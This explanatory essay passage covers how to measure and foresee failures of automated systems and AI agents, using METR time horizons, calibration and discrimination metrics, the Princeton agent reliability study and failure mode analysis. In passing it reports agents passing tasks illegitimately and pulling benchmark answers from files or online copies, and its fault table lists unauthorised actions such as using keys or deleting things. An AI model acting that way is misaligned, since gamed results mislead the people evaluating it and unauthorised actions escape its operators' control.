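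If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Thirty trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. It takes 59 such trials to show that a system is at least 95% reliable, 299 to show 99% and nearly 3,000 to show 99.9%. A single failure in 299 trials would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

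This only holds for the circumstances of the test, of course. Three thousand perfect judgements in sunshine prove nothing about rain.

Suppose the department has now tested 266 independent images in each condition, and the drone got 261 right in dry weather and 247 right in rain. It could state the operating envelope like this:

| Circumstance | Correct | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete bridge, daylight, dry | 98% | 95.7% to 99.2% |
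| Concrete bridge, daylight, rain up to 5 mm an hour | 93% | 89.1% to 95.4% |
| Heavier rain, snow, dusk or night | Not tested | No figure |
| Steel or masonry bridge | Not tested | No figure |

The last two rows are as important as the others, because an inspector who reads only "98% in dry weather" may assume the figure applies to a steel bridge. The table should also name the software version.

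### Task length as a circumstance for AI agents

The reliability of an AI agent that writes software depends heavily on the length of the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of this called the 50% time horizon, developed at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

To find an agent's horizon, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length is measured in human time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may well need only a few minutes for a two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are closer to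 those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project.

The horizons grew quickly in 2026. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The longest horizon a few weeks earlier had been about five hours. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

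Long time horizons are hard to estimate precisely. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 228 tasks behind that estimate, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while changing the doubling time by less than 10%. This helps forecasters, who care about the trend, but an operator deciding whether to give an agent a six-hour job needs to know the horizon itself.

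Few operators would accept a 50% chance of failure. They want to know how long a task can be before the agent's success rate falls below 99%.

### The constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same small chance of ruining the task in each minute of human working time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional horizon's worth of work, much as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

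chance of success = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks. Solving the formula for 99% success gives a task length of ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 1/69, of the horizon. The same agent would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

The evidence suggests that the hazard isn't constant, contrary to the model's assumption. The model's explanation is still appealing, since a long task is a chain of steps and a mistake at any step can make the whole task fail. The model is also easy to use, because an operator needs only one number.

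Agents' success rates fall more gradually with task length than the model implies. One sign of this is the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time. The model implies a ratio of 3.1 between them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in May 2026 that the best public models had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, a ratio of eight. The agents manage some very long tasks and fail some fairly short ones.

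The choice of curve has little effect near 50% success but a very large one at 99%. In METR's logistic curve, the odds of success equal the ratio of the 50% horizon to the task length, raised to a power. That power is 2/3 with METR's May figures, because the 50% horizon is 8 times the 80% horizon, 80% success means odds of 4 to 1, and 8^(2/3) = 4. The table below compares the two curves for a 12-hour horizon.

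| Success wanted | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 44 seconds |

Neither 99% figure is precise enough to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and any broken tasks would heavily affect the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a mistake in its setup, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. An operator who needs 99% reliability has to test the agent on short tasks from the actual job, and the agent has to complete about 300 of them without a failure.

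Results on tasks of similar length are further evidence against a constant hazard. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of that length were equally risky, an agent with a 50% chance of success that made six independent attempts at each would pass all six on only one task in 64. Much of the apparent randomness therefore comes from which task the agent gets, though repeated runs of the same task can also differ.

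This is encouraging for an operator. A GPT-5 agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks was much closer to the fog system than to the random one, provided that someone could work out which third each task belonged to.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. For tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models hardly increased with task length. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 98% of two-minute tasks and 71% of half-hour tasks, a difference that should have been easy to see.

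### The kind of work matters too

Task length is therefore useful to record, but a poor guide to reliability on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that the coding agents its researchers used completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. An engineer who knew only the 46% figure would trust the agents too little to check training runs and too much to write complex inference code.

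Measured reliability also depends on what counts as success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Someone who planned to leave the agent unattended would have to count those as failures. Automatic scoring can also overstate success. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs that had passed tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the passes illegitimate.

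Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success extrapolated from METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

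The comparison is rough because it relies on extrapolated values and some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap. METR's horizons measure reliability on clean, checkable software tasks, so they don't cover operators whose work is messier.

### Difficulty as a circumstance

Success on a hard task has been a poor guide to whether a language model can do an easier one. People usually judge what a colleague can do by how hard the task is, so they assume that someone who can solve a differential equation can also add.

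Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how the reliability of language models varies with task difficulty in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature*. They gave three families of models tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, graded by how hard people would find them. The models made more errors on harder tasks, but they also made some on the easiest ones, so there was no level of difficulty below which a person could safely stop checking. The larger, more heavily trained models were less likely to decline to answer, and gave wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided.

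The bridge drone's error rate varied with how difficult the task was for humans, but it was never near zero. An operator could still use that difficulty to decide where to check most.

Later researchers looked for better measures of difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues defined 18 scales for what a question requires, such as how much reasoning or how much knowledge of a particular science. A language model rated thousands of questions on each scale, following written descriptions of the levels. The researchers then recorded which questions each of 15 models got right and used the ratings to predict each model's success on other questions.

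This is like a time horizon with 18 dimensions instead of one. On each scale, a model has a level at which its success rate falls to about half. Suppose that level is 4 for reasoning but only 2 for chemistry. The model will then probably solve a puzzle that needs hard reasoning and no chemistry, but it may fail a routine question about an obscure compound, even one a chemist would call easy. Operators with a new task need to predict success on unfamiliar kinds of task, and the ratings did this better than methods that worked from the text of the question.

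The method has limits as a tool for operators. The experiments used questions with short answers, so they don't show that the scales would work for an agent that spends hours on a job. Somebody also has to measure every new model, although the question ratings can be reused.

The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old, so its examples are a poor guide to what current systems get wrong. Agents can now do a week of programming, which is far harder than solving anagrams. Their abilities are still uneven, but their weaknesses are different from those of the older models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's November tests that called for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well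 than people did.

Training is part of the explanation. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and works best where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which line of research to pursue, because the result may take months to become clear. As a rough rule, operators of today's agents can expect more failures where success is hard to check, and those failures are also the hardest for them to catch.

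## Testing whether failures can be foreseen

The bridge drone judges 93% of images correctly in rain. An inspector who knows this can expect seven mistakes in every hundred images taken in rain, but doesn't know which images the drone will get wrong. The mistakes may recur on the same images, or the drone may give some sign when it is likely to be wrong. If neither is true, the drone is no easier to check in rain than the random system.

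To find out which of these is true, testers need to run the same tasks several times and get a confidence figure for each task.

### Consistency, calibration and discrimination

Repeat-run consistency measures whether a system gets the same result when it attempts the same task again. For each task, let *p* be the share of runs that succeed. The consistency score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the system's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if four of the five agree, and 0.04 if three do. A system can therefore be consistent and wrong. That is still useful, because an operator who has seen it fail on a task can expect it to fail there again.

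The other measures compare a stated confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, with the result *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Calibration is agreement between the confidence a system states and how often it is right. The tester puts tasks with similar confidence into groups and finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of successes. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

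calibration error = Σ (*n*₍b₎ / *N*) × |success rate₍b₎ − average confidence₍b₎|

Here *n*₍b₎ is the number of tasks in group *b* and *N* is the total.

Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. To measure it, the tester takes every pair of one success and one failure and calculates the share in which the success had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. This share, called the AUROC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

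The Brier score is the mean squared error of the confidence figures, that is, the average of (*c* − *y*)². A lower score is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it.

Suppose two systems each attempt ten tasks and solve eight. System A reports 80% confidence on all ten. System B reports 95% on the eight it solves and 20% on the two it fails.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
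| Calibration error | 0 | 0.08 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.01 |

System A is perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence is 80% and it is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. System B's confidence is 5 percentage points too low when it succeeds and 20 points too high when it fails, so its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

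B is the better choice, although a buyer who looked only at calibration would choose A. A is well calibrated, but its failures are as hard to foresee as the random system's. An operator with time to check two tasks would catch both of B's failures, but only 0.4 of A's on average.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix. If past records show that tasks given 90% confidence succeed only 55% of the time, the operator can read "90%" as 55%. This kind of conversion doesn't help with System A, because it gives the same confidence to tasks likely to succeed and tasks likely to fail.

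A Brier score should be compared with a baseline, because it can improve only because the system succeeds more often. Someone who knows only that a system is right 80% of the time, and predicts 80% for every task, scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the system improves to 95% and the person predicts 95% instead, the score falls to about 0.05, even though the person has learned nothing about individual tasks.

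### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They use "accuracy" to mean the success rate, and "reliability" to mean an average of consistency, predictability and robustness (how well performance holds up when conditions change). They report harm separately because including it in the average could obscure a rare disaster.

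They chose two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds in a simulated database.

Each agent attempted every task five times. An AI model also rewrote each instruction five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real customers type. In other tests, the researchers injected faults such as timeouts and server errors, or changed the format of the data, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the agent to review its work and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

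The table below compares an older and a newer model from each of two companies. The figures come from three pages of the study's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (*GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Provider: Google*). Calibration is shown as one minus the calibration error, so higher is better in every row.

| | GPT-5.2, airline | GPT-5.5, airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA |
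|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 46.7% | 79.2% |
| Consistency of results | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

Robustness to rewording is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nearly a third of its successes when the wording changed. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 models scored from 0.76 to 0.96. An operator could easily miss this weakness, because two instructions with the same meaning don't look like different circumstances to a person.

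Most agents coped well with the injected faults, which Rabanser and colleagues find surprising because the same models are sensitive to phrasing. The test may have been gentle, though. It injected faults into a fifth of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the test software then retried each call up to three times, with a rising chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in a fault that the agent had to handle.

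Consistency of results ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of attempting a task.

An agent can get a high consistency score by failing nearly every time. The weakest agent on Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA* page did this, getting 12.9% of tasks right and scoring 0.84 for consistency, level with the best.

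A high consistency score is more encouraging for a stronger agent. If Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same 79% chance of success on every GAIA task, its consistency over five runs would average about 0.47. Its actual consistency was 0.84, so most of its failures must recur on the same tasks. Someone could in principle learn which tasks those are, but the agent's own confidence was almost no help in finding them, with an AUROC of only 0.57.

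Calibration has improved a lot in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it stayed flat or got worse. The best AUROC on either benchmark was 0.75, which means that when a successful task was paired with a failed one, even that agent was more confident in the success only about three-quarters of the time. The oldest model in the study, Claude 3 Haiku, had an AUROC of 0.41 on the airline tasks, slightly worse than chance (Princeton University, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*).

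Comparing Brier scores with a constant guess gives a similar result. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a Brier score of 0.20 on GAIA, while a person who always guessed the agent's average, 79%, would have had a better score of about 0.16. Only two of the 15 agents on that benchmark clearly beat this kind of guess. An operator who took the other agents' confidence figures at face value would have been better off ignoring them, although some would become useful after a conversion like the one above.

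### How far to trust these numbers

The airline results come from only 26 tasks. The original set had 50, but Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* page describes some of the errors, including answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy.

An agent that solves four-fifths of the remaining 26 tasks fails only about five. If each task counts as one observation, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95 for GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72. Repeat runs narrow the interval a little, but the apparent improvement over GPT-5.2 could still be due to chance. The GAIA figures are more reliable because, with 165 tasks, chance would rarely produce a fall as large as that from 0.77 to 0.57.

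Wrong answer keys also distort calibration scores, because they make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.56 for calibration on all 50 airline tasks and 0.77 on the clean ones. Checking the answers first can keep anyone who runs such a test on their own work from wrongly blaming the agent.

The study used one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results) for each benchmark. Another scaffold might produce a different profile. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness in models that let them do so, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than those tested.

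The final version corrected two problems in the preprint. Four readers noticed that the consistency formula scored a task zero if its runs disagreed at all, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The team also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file in their working folder or from copies online, and blocked access to both.

In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, the newest of them Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. An operator who uses a newer model has to run the tests again, but the method is simple enough to make that practical.

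### Asking the system before it starts

Rabanser and colleagues asked for confidence after the work was done. This suits an engineer reviewing a bug fix, but it comes too late for a refund that the agent has already paid. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes a case where the operator needs the warning early. An unmanned ground vehicle must leave a road network without being caught by a pursuer that its sensors detect only occasionally. The operator would like to know the vehicle's chance of escaping before approving a route, and to hear during the mission if it is not going as expected.

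Language models can give such a forecast when asked, but so far these have been mediocre. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before they wrote any code. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

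More capable models were not always better at this. Successive Claude models became less overconfident and better at discriminating between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. The GPT and Llama families showed neither trend, though several of their models discriminated better than most of the Claude models. The experiment is hard to repeat with reasoning models, because a model that works through a problem in hidden text before answering may have solved it by the time it states a forecast. That might not matter to an operator, as long as the model hasn't yet acted on the solution.

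Asking a model general questions about its skill works less well than asking it about particular tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. Performance also varied widely between tasks on the same data, so a hospital that had tested how well a model predicts which patients will return could not assume that the model would also predict their length of stay well.

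*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour in a set of evaluations, and how much extra information helps. The correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.04 when the model saw only an abstract description, 0.19 when it saw its own past results, and 0.24 when it saw the exact questions. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, but random variation in the results keeps the maximum achievable correlation below 1. The best method typically reached less than a third of that maximum.

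In the same study, when a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, received the same past results, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the outcome, compared to 0.19 for models predicting themselves. Models also did no better with their own history than with another model's, so the useful information was in the past results, where any competent reader could use it.

However, some evidence suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict them. This is compatible with the earlier, less favourable result if the information exists but takes special training to bring out. Most operators can only ask a finished model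 questions, so the earlier result is closer to their situation.

### Training a separate predictor

If the useful information is in the record, an organisation can build its own failure predictor. It collects past tasks and their results, and lists what anyone could have known before each task, such as the weather, the type of bridge or the length of the instruction. It then fits a model that estimates the chance of failure from those features, and tests the estimates on later tasks left out of the fitting. The same measures apply whether a person or a model produced the confidence figure.

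Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have built a research programme around this. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they treat an AI system as predictable if some method can reliably predict key indicators of its validity, such as whether an output will be correct. The method doesn't have to be part of the system. The 18 scales of task difficulty are one such method.

The programme also shows that no predictor can foresee failures that occur at random. Suppose a system succeeds 70% of the time and nothing about the task or the system affects which times those are. The best possible predictor gives a 70% chance of success every time, and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More data or computing power would not lower that score. Consistency is therefore worth measuring first, because if repeated runs of the same task have different outcomes, some failures can't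 be predicted from the task alone.

The fewer cases a predictor has to reject to make the rest accurate enough, the more useful it is to an operator. In the example with ten tasks, rejecting the two with the lowest confidence raises System B's accuracy on the rest from 80% to 100%. With System A, the operator can only guess which two to reject, so accuracy on the rest stays at 80% on average. A tester can plot accuracy on the remaining cases against the share rejected. Operators can then pick a point on the curve based on how many cases they have time to handle by hand.

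Rabanser and colleagues decided against using separate predictors in their study. Predictors need labelled data and must be fitted to one model, while asking a second AI model to judge the work adds delay and cost. Methods that read a model's internal activity usually can't be used through a commercial interface. The researchers conclude that self-assessment is the only method available to practitioners who use leading models in the ordinary way.

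That claim seems too strong. An airline whose agent handles thousands of refunds a week already has a record of which refunds its staff had to reverse, and could fit a simple predictor to it. The argument is more convincing for organisations with new or varied work, which have no such record.

Rare failures are another difficulty. The drone makes two errors in a hundred dry images, so an inspector would have to check about 5,000 images to collect a hundred errors to train the predictor. The training data also includes only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

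### Checking the operating envelope

A system can warn that a task falls outside its operating envelope without any data on past failures. The drone's software could check the bridge's material in the department's records and not classify cracks in steel, because nobody has tested it on steel. It could also check the rain gauge for conditions outside the envelope.

This can catch situations where the system's confidence is most likely to mislead. A drone trained on concrete might be 99% confident about a seam in a steel girder, and a failure predictor fitted to concrete bridges would have no basis for predicting an error.

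But an envelope check can't distinguish between cases inside the envelope. In moderate rain it would pass all hundred images, including the seven wrong ones. It can also stop untested work that would have gone well. And it only covers the features that somebody thought to include. A check on an airline agent might cover the type of request and the customer's country, but not whether the customer writes "Friday morning" or "fri AM". Rabanser and colleagues found that such details can change the result.

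| Source of warning | What it requires | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The system's stated confidence | A question to the system, and past results to correct the numbers | Failures that the system states with high confidence |
| A separate failure predictor | A labelled record of this system on similar work | New kinds of failure, and any that are down to chance |
| An envelope check | A list of tested circumstances, and a way to recognise them | Failures in ordinary, tested conditions |

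These warnings tend to miss different things, so it makes sense to use more than one. The envelope check should come first, because the figures behind the other two may not hold outside the envelope. Inside it, a predictor can use the system's stated confidence as one of its features, weighted according to the record.

Every extra warning also sends more good cases to the operator. If the envelope check flags 5% of cases and the predictor flags another 10%, the operator has 15% to review, and a team with time for only 10% will have to raise the limit on at least one of the two.

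### Whether capability will solve the problem

Some would say this work is a temporary nuisance, because AI agents are improving quickly and a system that never fails needs no forecast of its failures. On this view, developers could concentrate on capability, and predictability would follow.

Rabanser and colleagues partly accept this objection. An agent with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, and could be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence. But they reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and will probably stay far from perfect on benchmarks because researchers write harder benchmarks as agents improve. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as the fog system and the random system do.

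The data support the objection more than this reply suggests. The error rate on GAIA fell from 53% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. To match that, a checker would have had to find and correct three-fifths of the older model's errors. Calibration and robustness to rewording also improved in both pairs of models in the table. Overconfidence used to be much worse. When Scale AI first published results for one very hard benchmark, models got fewer than 10% of the answers right and had calibration errors above 80%.

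The main finding, that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has climbed, also depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues built their reliability score. Several of its components were already close to 1 in older models, so they had little room to rise. On GAIA, the overall score rose from 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, closing nearly two-fifths of the gap to a perfect score.

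Discrimination, which an operator needs to decide which cases to check, fell almost to chance from the older to the newer of the same two Gemini models. This drop is the best evidence against the objection. It may have happened because the older model failed many tasks in obvious ways, such as running into an error and giving up, and these failures were easy to rate with low confidence. The newer model solves those tasks, so its remaining failures are the ones that look like successes. If this explanation is right, the newer model may be no worse at judging any given task, but its operator still has fewer clues about which cases to check.

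GPT-5.5 is a less clear case. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that the model set records on important benchmarks but had difficulty distinguishing what it could answer correctly from what it couldn't. In the Princeton results, its average AUROC for this was 0.74, which was the second highest of the 15 models but still not good.

How much this matters depends on who sees the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. People also tend to give a better agent longer tasks and less supervision, and success rates fall as tasks get longer. An operator may then see as many failures as before, each coming after the agent has done more work.

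Capability could still eventually matter more than predictability for some fixed, narrow tasks, but someone would have to show that it does. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes nearly 3,000 trials without a failure in each circumstance, and until those are complete, operators need some way to tell which cases to check.

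## Listing the faults operators should expect

A warning that a case is doubtful doesn't show the operator what might be wrong with it. An inspector who gets a flagged image from the bridge drone can check it faster if they know that the drone tends to miss fine cracks in wet concrete. That tendency is a fault, a particular way a system goes wrong, with a cause and a visible or hidden effect. Engineers have long listed faults using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military documented in 1949.

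### How to make the list

The analyst names each function of the system and asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what the operator would see, how severe the result would be and what the operator should do. Each way of failing gets its own row. Here are four rows for the bridge drone, invented for illustration:

| Function | How it fails | Cause | What the inspector sees | Severity | What to do |
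|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the whole underside | Leaves a gap | The drone loses its satellite signal under a steel deck | A position warning and a hole in the coverage map | Moderate | Fly the gap again by hand |
| Mark images that show cracks | Misses a crack | A film of water hides fine cracks | Nothing | High | Examine every image of wet concrete, or come back when it is dry |
| Keep a safe distance from the bridge | Drifts into a pier | A motor wears out, and the controller compensates until it runs out of power | Steady flight, then a sudden lurch | High | Check the motor power before and during the flight, and land if it is unusually high |
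| Report the bridge's present condition | Reports last year's condition | New images fail to upload, so the software uses old ones | A normal report, with an old date on the images | High | Check the date |

The missed crack has no visible symptom, because an image wrongly marked "no crack" looks like any other image with that mark. The inspector therefore has to act on the circumstance in which the fault is likely, which in this case is easy to see. If a fault has neither a symptom nor a recognisable circumstance, the inspector can only check a random sample or find another way to measure the same thing.

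Engineers often rank faults by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. This is quick, but it can rank a nuisance above a deadly fault. A deadly fault that is rare and easy to spot might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a nuisance that is more common and harder to spot scores 3 × 4 × 4 = 48.

Rough estimates in real units are better. Suppose the drone loses its signal ten times a year, the inspector fails to notice 5% of the time, and each unnoticed gap costs $2,000. The expected cost is 10 × 0.05 × $2,000, or $1,000 a year. Suppose the drone also misses a serious crack twice a year, nobody notices 90% of the time, and each unnoticed crack costs $100,000. That expected cost is 2 × 0.9 × $100,000, or $180,000 a year. The silent fault is much rarer but deserves far more of the inspector's time.

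Pan and colleagues similarly define risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They warn that with AI agents, most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An average from a short record can therefore be far too low if no catastrophe has happened yet.

### Faults that surprise trained operators

Some of the most confusing faults occur when every part of the system is working as designed. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots, called it an automation surprise when the system does something the operator didn't expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. In *Automation Surprises* (1997), written with Charles Billings, they traced such surprises to a combination of three conditions: the system acts without an immediate instruction, the operator doesn't fully understand how it works, and the display gives weak feedback about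 what it is doing.

When the psychologist Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the 1980s, more than half said the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the aircraft.

Many of these surprises are mode errors, in which the operator does something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Suppose the bridge drone has a mode that keeps it two metres from the nearest surface. Pushing the stick forward in that mode makes the drone slide along the wall, but the same push in free flight sends it into the wall.

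Sarter and Woods pointed out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that mode errors become harder to avoid when a system can change modes by itself, for example when it reaches a set altitude. The operator then has to keep track of modes that nobody selected.

The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013 involved a mode error. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the Boeing 777 was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that instead began a climb, because the altitude set in the system was above the aircraft. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls the speed. Neither the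 two pilots at the controls nor the observer noticed the change.

At 500 feet the engines were idling and the airspeed was falling. It was 137 knots at that moment, the correct speed for the approach, so a glance at that number would have shown nothing wrong. The crew didn't try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

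The Board mainly found that the crew had mismanaged the descent and failed to monitor the airspeed. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not adequately described the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot, which made a mode error more likely. An analyst who listed only the parts that might break would have missed this fault, so analysts should also ask when a working function might stop without the operator intending it.

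The worn motor in the drone table is an example of Bainbridge's warning that a good controller can hide a developing fault. Suppose holding position in a light wind takes 50% power with healthy motors. As one motor wears, the controller raises its power to 60%, then 75%, then 95%, and the drone keeps hovering normally. When the motor needs 105%, more than is available, the drone lurches, and the inspector has a second or two to take over an aircraft that is already close to a pier. The drone's position doesn't reveal the fault until then, but the motor power has been rising for weeks. An analyst can find such faults by asking what the controller is compensating for and how much margin it has left. The remaining margin would also be a good basis for an automatic alert.

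Stale data is confusing because it was once correct and still looks normal. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted aground after losing the signal from its satellite antenna. Its navigation system was estimating the position from speed and heading, and the autopilot kept steering by those estimates without correcting for wind or current.

Pan and colleagues give a newer example, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that has been replaced and the language model presents it as current. No single component seems to have failed, because the retrieval tool found a real document, the model reported it accurately, and the technician followed the instructions. To catch this fault, an analyst has to look at what passes from one component to the next. A simple remedy is to print the procedure's date beside each answer.

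### Faults of AI systems

An analyst identifying the faults to expect in an AI system can start with the twelve that Pan and colleagues list, along with their typical causes, signs and controls. The table below describes five of the faults in plainer words.

| Fault | Possible signs | Ways to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Wrong answers stated with high confidence | Correct the confidence figures against past results, and pass doubtful cases to a person |
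| Invented content | Missing citations, or claims that contradict the source | Require evidence first, and check where it came from |
| Tool failure | A jump in tool errors, or tasks that take more steps than usual | Monitor the tools, and cut off a failing one automatically |
| Stale memory | Old information in new work, or the same unsupported claim again | Let old entries expire, and reject claims that contradict better evidence |
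| Unauthorised action | Actions outside the task, use of passwords or keys, attempts to delete things | Give few permissions, check actions independently, ask a person to confirm, and keep a way to undo |

Most of these signs are easier for an engineer with the logs to see than for an operator with one answer on a screen. For example, an operator can recognise overconfidence only by comparing many answers with what turned out to be true, because a wrong answer can look as confident as a right one.

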